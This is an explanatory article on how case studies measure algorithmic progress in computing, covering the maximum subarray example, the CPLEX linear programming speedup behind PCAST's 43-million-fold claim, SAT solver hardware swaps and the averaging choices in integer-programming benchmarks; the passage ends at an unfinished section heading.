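# Measuring Algorithmic Progress in AI and Computing: Case Studies and Their Limits

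## What algorithmic progress is and how a case study measures it

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a fixed amount of computing hardware can compute, due to better methods. It is one of two broad reasons why computers do more work than they used to; the other is faster hardware. For example, if a new program produces the same answer as an old one in less time on the same computer, the improvement is algorithmic progress.

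For decades, people relied on case studies to estimate how fast algorithms improve, using one or a few problems that the author had chosen. MIT News, in *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (2021), called this evidence "largely anecdotal" because it came from particular algorithms that people assumed were representative of the rest. Building such an estimate takes a few definitions and two short formulas, and shows how much the estimate depends on the author's choices.

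### Problems, instances and steps

In computer science, a problem is a general question with a rule for telling right answers from wrong ones. Putting a list of names in alphabetical order is a problem. A particular list is an instance of it, and the list's length is the input size, n. *Introduction to Algorithms*, the MIT course notes by Demaine, Ku and Solomon, defines an algorithm as a procedure that maps each input to a single output. An algorithm solves a problem only if its output is correct for every possible input, so a procedure that sorts most lists but not all of them does not solve the sorting problem. Usually several algorithms solve the same problem. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) calls such a group an algorithm family and counts 18 members in the family that sorts lists by comparing items.

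Demaine and colleagues compare algorithms by counting steps, because running time depends on the machine. A step is a basic operation, such as adding or comparing two numbers, that takes a fixed time. The number of steps normally rises with the size of the input, n. In Sherry and Thompson's example, sorting n file names takes 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500 steps for 1,000 names. Computer scientists drop the one-half and the smaller term and write O(n²), which means that some constant multiple of n² is an upper limit on the number of steps. This is the algorithm's asymptotic complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with input size, ignoring constant factors. Unless an author specifies otherwise, it refers to the worst case, the input of size n that needs the most steps.

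For an input of 1,000 items, an O(n) algorithm needs on the order of 1,000 steps, an O(n log n) algorithm about 10,000 and an O(n²) algorithm a million. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, even the slowest of these finishes in a millisecond. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take 10²⁸¹ millennia for the same 1,000 items, according to Demaine and colleagues. As far as anyone knows, some problems that people care about require exponential time. The best-known is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Every known algorithm that guarantees the exact answer takes exponential time or worse. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, note that solving one instance with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, as well as analysis tailored to that instance.

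### Faster machines and fewer steps

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Intel's *Moore's Law*, Moore made his first prediction in 1965, when he expected the number to double every year, and revised it to every two years in 1975.

Hardware determines how many operations a computer can perform in a given time, and the algorithm determines how many operations the task requires, as Sherry and Thompson explain in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of their study. Running time is the number of operations required divided by the number performed per second, so gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. A machine that is ten times faster, running an algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations, finishes in a hundredth of the time. Someone who has only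 the before and after times knows the combined speedup and must find a way to separate the algorithm's contribution from the hardware's.

Hardware improved fairly smoothly under Moore's law, while Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues (2020) likewise expect gains from software and algorithms to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" as chip miniaturisation nears its limits. A yearly percentage describes smooth improvement much better than it describes jumps, but people use it for both because there would otherwise be no common unit.

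Two formulas produce that percentage. The first gives the speedup factor for a given input size:

speedup = steps(old) / steps(new)

The second spreads the speedup over t years, in the way one works out the annual return on an investment:

yearly improvement = speedup^(1/t) − 1

A doubling every two years is an annual growth rate of 2^(1/2) − 1, or about 41%. A 100-fold speedup over ten years is about 58% a year.

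### A worked example

The maximum subarray problem is to find the run of neighbouring numbers in a list with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the answer is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5. Negative numbers make the problem interesting because the best run may include a small one to reach a large positive number beyond it. Ulf Grenander of Brown University encountered the problem in the 1970s while looking for patterns in digitised pictures. Jon Bentley's column *Algorithm Design Techniques* (1984), later reprinted in his book *Programming Pearls*, describes how the solution improved.

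The brute-force method adds up every run of consecutive numbers and keeps the largest total. There are about n²/2 runs, each up to n numbers long, so the method is O(n³). Grenander himself found an O(n²) method. One way to do this is to get each run's sum by adding one number to the sum of the run one shorter, instead of adding from the beginning again.

Michael Shamos, then at Carnegie Mellon University, reduced this to O(n log n). His algorithm cuts the list in half, finds the best run in each half by the same procedure, finds the best run that straddles the cut, and keeps the best of the three. A list of 1,000 numbers can be halved only about ten times, and each level of halving takes about n steps.

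The statistician Jay Kadane then found an O(n) algorithm, which goes through the list once. At each position it updates the best sum of a run ending there, resetting it to zero if it turns negative, and stores the highest sum so far. On the list above, the sums at each position are 3, 0, 4, 3, 5, 0, 1, and the highest is 5. No correct algorithm can improve on O(n), because it has to read every number at least once.

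Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)*, an entry in the database that Sherry and Thompson built for their study, dates the first two methods to 1977, Shamos's to 1978 and Kadane's to 1982. Going from n³ steps to n steps is a speedup of n². For a list of 1,000 numbers that is a million, and for a list of a million numbers it is 10¹². The yearly rate then depends on the years one divides by:

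| Input size | Total speedup | Spread over 1977–1982 | Spread over 1977–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5-fold a year | 12% a year |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 16-fold a year | 39% a year |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 250-fold a year | 93% a year |

These results all come from correctly applying the same two formulas to the same four algorithms. The short window covers the years in which the improvement happened, and the long one adds 37 years in which no further asymptotic improvement was possible. Li and colleagues use a long window like this, counting t from the year of the first algorithm for the problem, which seems fairer for comparing many problems. But it still produces figures, such as 39%, that don't describe any actual year.

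The figure is also close enough to the pace of hardware that the choice of hardware measure determines which improved faster. At 39% a year, algorithms for this problem improved slightly more slowly than a doubling every two years, the usual pace for transistor counts. But transistor counts are only a stand-in for speed. In their earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson cite a measure by which hardware improved 50,000-fold from 1978. If that gain runs to 2017, where their chip benchmark series ends, hardware improved about 32% a year, more slowly than the algorithms. The algorithms improved faster than hardware on both measures for lists of a million numbers, and more slowly on both for lists of ten. Input size matters for other problems too. For nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson calculate a 15-fold improvement at an input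 size of 100 and about a 4 million-fold improvement at 100 million.

Even the date of 1982 is doubtful. It may come from a derivation of a linear algorithm that the computer scientist David Gries published that year. Bentley writes that Grenander described the problem to Shamos in 1977, that Shamos designed his algorithm overnight, and that Kadane heard about it at a seminar a few days after Bentley did and designed the linear method "within a minute". *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem* (Kadane, 2023) also places the seminar in the late 1970s. If the whole sequence fits into one year, the short-window rate for 1,000 numbers rises from 16-fold to a million-fold a year. The long-window rate does not change, which is an advantage of using it.

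Step counts also leave out constant factors. Bentley ran the programs on a single computer, a VAX-11/750, and fitted a formula to the times. For 1,000 numbers, brute force takes 0.94 hours and the linear algorithm 0.033 seconds, a ratio of about 100,000, while the asymptotic calculation gives a million. Most of the gap comes from the constant factors that O notation drops, since brute force performs only about n³/6 additions. Over the long window, the measured ratio gives 32% a year instead of 39%, a smaller difference than the choice of input size makes.

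Bentley also tried to make the constant factors matter as much as possible. He and a colleague ran the cubic algorithm in tuned code on a Cray-1 supercomputer, and he ran the linear one in interpreted BASIC on a TRS-80, a cheap microcomputer. The constant factors differed by a ratio of about 6.5 million, equivalent to some 45 years of doubling every two years, though part of the difference came from the slow programming language. With 1,000 numbers, the Cray took 3 seconds and the TRS-80 took 20. They took the same time at about 2,500 numbers. With a million numbers, the Cray would have needed 95 years and the TRS-80 5.4 hours.

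### The steps of a case study

Progress on the maximum subarray problem is unusually easy to measure because the problem has a precise definition and only a handful of algorithms. Case studies of commercially or scientifically important problems follow the same steps, but each step involves more judgement.

1. Pick a problem. It needs a record of older methods to compare with, and preferably a definition that makes it clear when an answer is right. Weather forecasting has the record but, as Sherry and Thompson point out, such benchmarks lack either a mathematically defined problem or answers that anyone can verify as optimal.

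2. Pick instances. For the maximum subarray problem only their size matters much. Elsewhere two instances of equal size can differ enormously in difficulty. Kadane gives the example of linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints: its worst-case analysis was poor, yet people had used it successfully on very large problems. A worst-case step count would have missed that success, and a test on real problems depends on which ones the tester collects.

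3. Remove the effect of hardware. The author can count steps, or run the old and new programs on the same machine as Bentley did. If only old timings survive, the author has to estimate how much faster machines have become and divide by that.

4. Choose a yardstick. Steps and seconds are two candidates, and the size of the largest instance that fits into a given time is another. By Bentley's figures, the cubic algorithm handles 67 numbers in a second and the linear one 30,000, an improvement of about 450-fold. Given an hour, the same comparison yields more than 100,000-fold. Accuracy complicates things further. Li and colleagues describe a travelling salesman algorithm that runs in O(n³) time and finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. Whether this is a huge advance or a solution to a different problem depends on whether the yardstick demands the exact answer. In machine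 learning nearly all answers are approximate, so Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, fix a level of performance and count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model to that level.

5. Turn the result into a yearly rate, which means choosing a first and a last year.

6. Generalise from the problem to computing as a whole, or from the past to the future.

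The last step has the least support from the data. Grenander was interested in two-dimensional pictures and had reduced the problem to a single list only to understand it better. Algorithms for the list version improved from O(n³) to the theoretical optimum. According to Bentley, the two-dimensional version was still open eight years after Grenander posed it, and the known algorithms were so slow that he gave up on that approach to pattern matching. If the rate of improvement for one problem does not carry over to its own two-dimensional form, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to sorting or scheduling without further evidence. This is why Sherry and Thompson surveyed 113 algorithm families.

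AI forecasters want to know the rate of algorithmic progress because better methods reduce the hardware needed to reach a given level of capability, so a forecast that tracks only chips and spending will predict that new systems arrive later than they do. The rate also matters for regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors trying to detect the training of a system with a given capability would have to monitor more and more computing hardware over time, or monitor a large share of it from the start. How much more depends on the yearly rate of progress. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho shows that for AI, too, this rate varies with the chosen benchmark and level of performance.

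## Separating algorithms from hardware: the 43-million-fold speedup in linear programming

The best-known case study of algorithmic progress concerns linear programming, which finds the best plan when costs, earnings and the use of limited resources are proportional to the amounts in the plan. Suppose a bakery earns 2 euros on each loaf and 5 on each cake. A loaf takes one unit of flour and one of oven time, and a cake takes two of flour and three of oven time. With 100 units of flour and 120 of oven time, the bakery earns the most, 220 euros, by making 60 loaves and 20 cakes. This problem is a linear program, where "program" is an older word for a plan.

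The general form is:

minimise cᵀx subject to Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u

Here x is the list of amounts to choose, c gives the cost of each, A and b express the constraints, and l and u are the lowest and highest amounts allowed. A profit counts as a negative cost, and an extra variable for unused flour turns the flour limit into an equation.

On a graph, the bakery's possible plans fill a four-sided area, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the result improves. It might start with baking nothing, move to 40 cakes (200 euros), and then move to the best mix. With thousands of variables there are too many corners to check them all, so a good rule for choosing the next corner matters a great deal. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*,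 recalls that an early linear program with 77 variables took 120 person-days to solve. By the mid-1980s, he writes, the general feeling was that the simplex algorithm had little room left to improve.

### The claim

In 2010, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) sent Barack Obama a report called *Designing a Digital Future*. In a box headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", the council wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

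The example comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. A production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, using the computers and algorithms of the day. By 2003 it could be solved in about a minute, 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

PCAST gave only two figures to support its claim about "many areas", and both come from the same area of computing. Besides the 43-million-fold speedup in linear programming, it cited a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain between 1991 and 2008 in mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming where some of the amounts must be whole numbers. PCAST also named speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics, but said progress there is difficult to quantify because it involves quality as much as speed.

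The claim spread anyway. The New York Times reported it in March 2011, and Lazowska (2011), in *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law*, quoted his own comment to the newspaper that algorithms had made even the gains of Moore's law "look trivial". He granted that progress in non-numerical tasks was harder to measure, but thought recent advances in language understanding and computer vision suggested the same trend. AI forecasters later used the figure too.

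### Bixby's test

PCAST's figures match a test that Robert Bixby ran in late 2002, though PCAST did not mention him. Bixby had co-founded the company behind CPLEX, a commercial program for solving linear programs, and he still had its first version, from 1988. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes the test, which used a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Every version of CPLEX ran on the same kind of machine, a PC with a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor.

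The 1988 version started on 13 November and finished after 29.8 days.

| CPLEX version | Solving time | Speedup since 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The 43,500-fold speedup is reliable for this one model because Bixby used the same hardware throughout and let the slow run finish instead of stopping it at a time limit.

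Much of the progress in CPLEX came from switching methods. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, describes an airline model with only 4,420 constraints. In 1987, CPLEX ran on it for seven hours on a Cray X-MP supercomputer and still had not found a workable plan. Bixby's team later tried the dual simplex algorithm, which starts from plans that look too good because they break some of the constraints, and repairs them step by step. With an improved rule for choosing each step, it solved the model in 273 seconds on a workstation. The original simplex method took 27,765 seconds on the same workstation, about 100 times as long. A barrier method, which moves through the interior of the region of possible plans instead of along its edges, took 1,400 seconds.

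### Where the 82 years come from

The 82-year figure was calculated rather than measured, apparently by multiplying Bixby's 29.8 days by the hardware factor of 1,000, which gives 29,800 days, or 81.6 years. This is a reconstruction, but the result rounds to 82, and dividing 82 years by one minute gives PCAST's 43 million.

A typical computer of 1988 also probably could not have run the model at all. Storing one number for each of the 1,584,000 variables takes about 12.7 megabytes at eight bytes each, before counting any constraints. Bixby mentions a comparison of early PC programs for linear programming, run on a machine with 640 kilobytes of memory.

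The factor of 1,000 depends on which old computer one has in mind. Grötschel (2004), in *Or on OR*, a lecture in which he credited Bixby for these figures, listed several hardware comparisons. From a Sun 3/50, a 1980s desktop workstation, to a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 the speedup was 800-fold. If speed rises in proportion to clock rate, this becomes about 940-fold for Bixby's 2.0 GHz machine, so the 1,000 may be a rounded version of it. The other old machines in the list were much faster than the Sun. Grötschel compared them with a Compaq server that was, by the same figures, about as fast as Bixby's PC, so multiplying 29.8 days by each factor gives a rough 1988 solving time:

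| Old machine | Hardware speedup | Implied time with CPLEX 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun 3/50 workstation | 900 | 73 years |
| Intel 386 PC | 400 | 33 years |
| IBM 3090 mainframe | 45 | 3.7 years |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 10 | 10 months |

Comparing a desktop with a desktop is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary buyer gets. But "the computers of the day" included the Cray, and starting from it would make the total speedup around 430,000 instead of 43 million. The algorithmic factor is the same in every row, because Bixby measured it without using an old machine.

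### From factors to yearly rates

From 1988 to 2003, algorithms for this model became 43,500 times faster, or about twice as fast each year, while hardware became 1,000 times faster, or about 60% faster each year. Algorithmic progress seems to have been steady, at about 2.0-fold a year before the 1997 result and 2.1-fold after it.

Bixby (2009) lists very different results for another model, used for next-day planning. It took more than 40 hours to solve with CPLEX 1.0, 18 minutes with the 1994 version and 12 minutes with the 2004 version. The total speedup was at least 200-fold, but the decade from 1994 to 2004 contributed only a factor of 1.5, or 4% a year.

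The production-planning model was also not typical of Bixby's own tests. Over a whole collection of models, Bixby put the average gain from 1988 to 2004 at 3,300-fold for algorithms and 1,600-fold for hardware, or 1.66-fold and 1.59-fold per year. Algorithms still improved more than hardware, but not "vastly" more. The algorithmic gain in PCAST's example was 13 times the average.

Multiplying 3,300 by 1,600 gives a combined speedup of about 5.3 million, a figure Grötschel (2014) still presented ten years later in *Future perspectives of optimization*. Some retellings since then omit the hardware contribution. *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future Part 2*, a blog post from Gurobi, the solver company Bixby later co-founded, says that linear programming algorithms alone became five million times faster.

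The rapid progress also stopped soon after the test. In his 2017 lecture, Bixby warned that there had been "little progress since 2004". In 2022 he reported no significant algorithmic gains between 2004 and about 2015, followed by roughly a threefold improvement in simplex algorithms on large models. If the production-planning model shared in that improvement, its total gain from 1988 to 2022 is about 130,000-fold, or 41% a year. Projecting the 1988–2003 rate forward would have predicted a further 700,000-fold gain between 2003 and 2022.

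### What multiplying the factors assumes

PCAST's split treats the total speedup as a hardware factor times an algorithm factor. With T for solving time, the total is

T(old code, old machine) / T(new code, new machine)

and one can break it up by way of the old code on the new machine:

hardware factor = T(old code, old machine) / T(old code, new machine)

algorithm factor = T(old code, new machine) / T(new code, new machine)

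The middle term cancels, so the product is exact if someone has measured both factors on the same model. Bixby measured the algorithm factor. The hardware factor of 1,000 seems to be a general figure for the machines, so the 82-year figure is right only if the faster hardware would have sped up CPLEX 1.0 by about that much on this model.

The speedup from faster hardware varies between linear programs, even with the same solver. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran an old version of CPLEX on 33 linear programs, using an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern Intel i7. The new machine was 21 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 16-fold to nearly 47-fold. If the factor of 1,000 is an average with the same relative spread, the 82-year figure could be anywhere from about 60 to 180 years.

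A more serious difficulty is that the split between hardware and algorithms may depend on which is upgraded first. Either order gives the same total speedup, but the two give the same split only if the new code beats the old code by the same factor on both machines, that is, if the two factors are independent. CPLEX 9.0 would also need to be 43,500 times faster than CPLEX 1.0 on a computer from 1988, and Bixby's test does not show whether it is.

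Gains from algorithms and hardware are probably not independent, because people design algorithms for the machines they have. In the 1960s, one mixed-integer program ran on an IBM 7094 that had only tape storage, so it had to search each branch of possibilities to the bottom before turning back. Bixby writes that the larger IBM 360 machines made it possible to try methods that would have been "unworkable" before. Whether barrier or simplex algorithms are better also depends partly on the processor, because programmers can divide the work of barrier methods among many cores, while attempts to do the same for simplex algorithms had essentially failed as of 2012.

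Some speedups depend on both hardware and algorithms. In the 1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker Silicon Graphics built a barrier solver about 40 times faster than IBM's rival program. Bixby attributes a factor of 3 to 4 to newer hardware, 3 to 4 to a better way of ordering the calculations, and 4 to 5 to spreading the work over eight processors. That last factor required both the eight processors and code rewritten to use them, so it could be credited to either hardware or algorithms, and the choice would change the result of a case study.

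Koch and colleagues estimate that between about 2001 and 2020 hardware made linear programming 20 times faster and algorithms made it nine times faster. But they measured the hardware gain with programs that used a single core, and let the new solvers use up to eight. Any benefit from the extra cores therefore counts as algorithmic progress, which may partly explain why they found a ninefold gain over a period in which Bixby saw little. They say that the two sources of progress "cannot be easily separated".

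### Swapping old and new

Running new software on an old machine and old software on a new one allows a direct comparison of algorithmic and hardware progress. In 2017, Bixby told an audience that for mixed-integer programming, current software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current computer.

This looks like another calculation. On the preceding slide, Bixby had put the machine-independent gain since 1991 at more than 1.3 million by multiplying the speedups from one software version to the next. Dividing that by 300 leaves a factor of about 4,300 for hardware, or 38% a year, which is close to a doubling every two years. If this is how he arrived at the 300, the comparison assumes that software and hardware gains are independent and can't be used to test whether they are. Running the swap would also be hard, because Koch and colleagues found no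 current solver that would run on the old 32-bit computers, and their old programs failed on one of the newer systems.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did carry out a swap, but for a different problem. SAT, or satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, "a or b, and not both" is true when a is true and b is false. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs and software.

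The old machine was a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one was a 2019 server with 2.6 GHz Xeon processors. Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers and three new ones on both machines, with 200 instances, a limit of 900 seconds for each and the same 512 megabytes of memory. The table gives the number of instances solved:

| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
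| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

The swap compares the new solvers on the 1999 machine with the old solvers on the 2019 machine. The new solvers solve 94 instances on average and the old ones 80, but both groups reach 124 if we count every instance solved by at least one solver in the group. Fichte and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner", with a slight advantage for the new software. Two decades of progress in algorithms and in hardware therefore contributed about equally here, unlike in the linear programming estimate, which credits algorithms with a 43,000-fold speedup and hardware with a 1,000-fold one.

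Because the table has all four combinations, it also shows how much the effect of hardware depends on the solver. Grasp solved three more instances on the 2019 machine than on the 1999 one, while MapleSat19 solved 118 more. The ranking of the new solvers also reverses between the machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, is the best on the 2019 machine and the worst on the 1999 one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

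That would be a clear case of dependence, but the counts alone don't prove it. Even if the new machine sped up every solver by the same factor, a 900-second limit on the old machine would be equivalent to a much shorter limit on the new one. A solver that starts slowly but does well on long runs would then rank lower on the old machine. Distinguishing the two explanations requires running times for the same instances on both machines.

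The result also depends on which solvers count as old. SAT solvers improved abruptly around 2000, when conflict-driven clause learning became the dominant technique. A solver using it records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it. All three old solvers in the challenge already did this, and two of them are newer than the "old" computer. Fichte and colleagues also tried two solvers from 1998 and 2000, Satz and SATO, which solved only 9 and 19 instances on the 2019 machine. A team running only these two on new hardware would have lost badly, although Grasp, the oldest of the six solvers in the challenge, solved 76 instances on that machine.

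To make the comparison depend less on programming skill, Fichte and colleagues used solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. His clause-learning solver solved 31 instances on the 1999 machine. His solver for the older method solved 4 on the 2019 machine, or 45 with a preprocessor that simplifies the formula first. The algorithmic advance therefore mattered much more than the hardware advance when the preprocessor was left out, but less when it was included.

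As with linear programming, a later account stated the finding more strongly. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a 2023 article that the same three researchers wrote with Daniel Le Berre, cites the challenge and states that algorithmic progress "dominates". The 2020 paper had warned that its results might not carry over to other sets of instances. Its own set excluded many of the newest competition problems because they were too large to run on the 1999 machine.

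## Choosing the test problems: integer programming and satisfiability solvers

PCAST's other figure, the 30,000-fold algorithmic gain in mixed-integer programming, appears to come from a test on almost 2,000 models, so it does not depend on one lucky example. The result is still affected by which models are included, how long the programs are allowed to run and how the results are averaged. Two ways of averaging this test's results give speedups of 68 and 29,530.

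Some amounts in a mixed-integer program must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks a freight company sends out. Solvers begin by ignoring that requirement and solving the ordinary linear program. If the answer includes 3.5 trucks, the solver creates two new problems, one with at most three trucks and one with at least four, and treats each the same way. This produces a tree of linear programs, called nodes. The solver can abandon a branch once the best fractional plan in it is worse than a whole-number plan it has already found. The number of nodes needed ranges from one to millions, depending on the model.

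The size of a mixed-integer program is a poor guide to its difficulty. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010), which describes a public library of test models, mentions problems with 60 variables and 6 constraints that can be extremely hard, and others with 100,000 variables that take less than a minute to solve. A tester therefore can't calculate the speedup from the problem size n, as one can for the maximum subarray problem, and has to run solvers on particular instances.

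### Solvers of 2001 against solvers of 2020

Koch and colleagues measured the algorithmic gain since about 2001 by running old and new solvers on the same modern computer. For each instance, they used the times of the fastest old solver and the fastest new one. They had good reason not to follow a single product, because in tests for an earlier edition of MIPLIB, three commercial solvers were about equally fast on average, but on individual instances the fastest could be 1,000 times as fast as the slowest.

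This gave average speedups of ninefold for linear programs and 50-fold for mixed-integer programs. Over 20 years, that is 12% and 22% a year, compared with 16% for the 20-fold gain from hardware. So algorithms improved more slowly than hardware for linear programs but faster for mixed-integer programs, even though a mixed-integer solver spends much of its time solving linear programs.

The 50-fold average also covers very different instances. Koch and colleagues ran a few mixed-integer programs with old solvers on their Pentium III and with new solvers on the modern Intel i7. The speedups here combine hardware and algorithms:

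| Instance | Nodes, old → new | Time, old → new | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nw04 | 131 → 24 | 54 s → 1.6 s | 33 |
| mas76 | 467,454 → 192,719 | 198 s → 3.5 s | 57 |
| air05 | 1,961 → 2,189 | 440 s → 2.1 s | 209 |
| cap6000 | 16,768 → 1 | 268 s → 0.1 s | 2,680 |
| neos-1171737 | 28,354 → 1 | 32 hours → 2.7 s | 43,725 |

If hardware contributed a factor of about 20 in each case, algorithms sped up nw04 by a factor of less than 2 and neos-1171737 by a factor of about 2,200. The biggest speedups came where new methods for simplifying a model or ruling out fractional plans shrank the search tree, in the best case to a single node. A case study based on only one of these models could use correct timings and still report almost no algorithmic progress, or far more progress than hardware made, depending on the model.

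Some of this variation is luck. A solver often has to choose between options that look equally good, and an arbitrary early choice can lead it through a completely different tree. For *MIPLIB 2010*, the researchers shuffled the order of the variables and constraints in 67 models, 100 times each, and solved every version with the same program. Shuffling doesn't change the mathematical problem, but for one model the slowest version took 915 times as long as the fastest, nearly two hours instead of a few seconds. The effect was much smaller over the whole collection. Always picking the best order would have cut the total time by a factor of 1.8, and always picking the worst would have raised it by a factor of 3.8. Averaging over dozens of models can therefore reveal a modest improvement, while a speedup of several hundred times on a single mixed-integer program may be partly chance.

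### Harder instances, larger speedups

Koch and colleagues also review earlier studies of CPLEX, the solver in Bixby's production-planning test. Two were by Bixby and co-workers, and one was by Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling. Each covered hundreds or thousands of models, and each found much larger gains on the difficult ones:

| Study | Period | Models | Average speedup | Speedup on difficult models |
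| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bixby, linear | 1997–2001 | 677 | 2.3 | over 20 |
| Bixby and co-workers, mixed-integer | 1997–2002 | 758 | 12 | 528 |
| Achterberg and Wunderling, mixed-integer | 2002–2012 | 2,928 | 4.71 | up to 78.6 |

"Difficult" means models with more than 500,000 constraints in the first row and models that took the old version more than 27 hours in the second. The yearly rate for the study in the second row is 64% using the average and 250% using the difficult models. A company that solves routine planning problems every night would have noticed something like the lower rate, while a company whose model had never finished overnight might have noticed the higher one.

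Hard instances have more room for improvement, because a large tree has more nodes to eliminate. But sorting instances by the old solver's time probably exaggerates the difference. The slow group includes some instances on which the old solver was slow only by chance, and a different solver of equal quality would tend to do better on those. Shuffling the input can change a running time by a factor of hundreds, so this effect could be large. Sorting by the new solver's time would bias the comparison in the other direction.

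### When the old solver never finishes

Testers can rarely wait a month for an old program, as Bixby did, so they set a time limit. If the old solver reaches the limit, its true time is unknown and so is the speedup. Here is a small invented example:

| Instance | Old solver | New solver | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 s | 5 s | 2 |
| B | 1,000 s | 10 s | 100 |
| C | does not finish | 20 s | unknown |

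The tester can leave out C, or can pretend that the old solver finished exactly at the limit. Some testers add a penalty and count an unfinished run as, say, ten times the limit. They also have to choose an average. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the k speedups divided by k, and the geometric mean is the kth root of their product:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)^(1/k)

| Treatment of C | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
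| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it out | 51 | 14 |
| Count it as 1 hour | 94 | 33 |
| Count it as 24 hours | 1,474 | 95 |
| Count it as 240 hours | 14,434 | 205 |

The arithmetic mean of the speedups depends almost entirely on the largest one. It can also make each of two solvers look faster than the other. If one solver is ten times faster on one instance and ten times slower on another, its mean speedup is (10 + 0.1)/2, or about 5, and so is the other solver's. The geometric mean is 1 for both, which is why most studies of solvers use it. But users can't use it to predict how long a whole batch of jobs will take, since that depends mainly on the slowest jobs.

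Many testers use a variant, the shifted geometric mean. They add a constant to every running time before averaging and subtract it again afterwards:

shifted mean time = ((t₁ + c) × (t₂ + c) × … × (tₖ + c))^(1/k) − c

When c is one second, cutting a running time from 0.02 to 0.01 seconds barely changes the average, while cutting it from 200 to 100 seconds counts as nearly a halving. Koch and colleagues use a one-second shift, and *Decision Tree for Optimization Software*, Hans Mittelmann's public collection of solver benchmarks, also reports shifted geometric means.

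No kind of geometric mean solves the problem of instance C. If the old solver fails on a fraction f of the instances, multiplying the time counted for those by k multiplies the geometric mean by k^f. In the example, f is one third, so counting 24 hours instead of one multiplies the result by 24^(1/3), or about 2.9. Since k has no natural upper limit, the speedup has none either.

Koch and colleagues show how much this matters for real data. They used the benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, which has 240 instances. The solvers from around 2001 failed to solve 149 of these within 24 hours, even on a modern computer, while the new solvers needed 104 seconds on average for the same 149. Depending on the time limit and the penalty, the overall speedup comes out as:

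| Time counted for an unsolved instance | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The limit itself | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

Koch and colleagues conclude that a tester who is free to choose the instances and the time limit can reach any speedup factor. They therefore reported two results separately: a 50-fold speedup on the instances that both generations of solvers could finish, and the 62% of the MIPLIB 2017 set that only the new solvers could finish. This seems the most honest way to report the data, but the 50-fold figure covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer programs that both generations could solve within 24 hours. For this reason, Koch and colleagues think their averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress.

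Giving the old solvers more time would not have closed the gap. They needed between two and 24 hours for only 14 instances, so a computer 12 times as fast would have let them finish just those 14 more within two hours. For most of the rest, nobody knows how much faster a computer would have to be for the old solvers to succeed. The progress on these instances therefore has no known equivalent in hardware speed.

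Large linear programs can also go from unsolvable to solvable. In January 2008, researchers published a model with 29 million variables that no program could solve. CPLEX solved it in April 2009 after running for 139 days. About ten years later, solvers on a larger machine needed 16.5 hours. Software and hardware together made the later solution 200 times faster, but Koch and colleagues can only describe the first year's change, from unsolved to solved, as "infinite progress".

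### How 68 became 29,530

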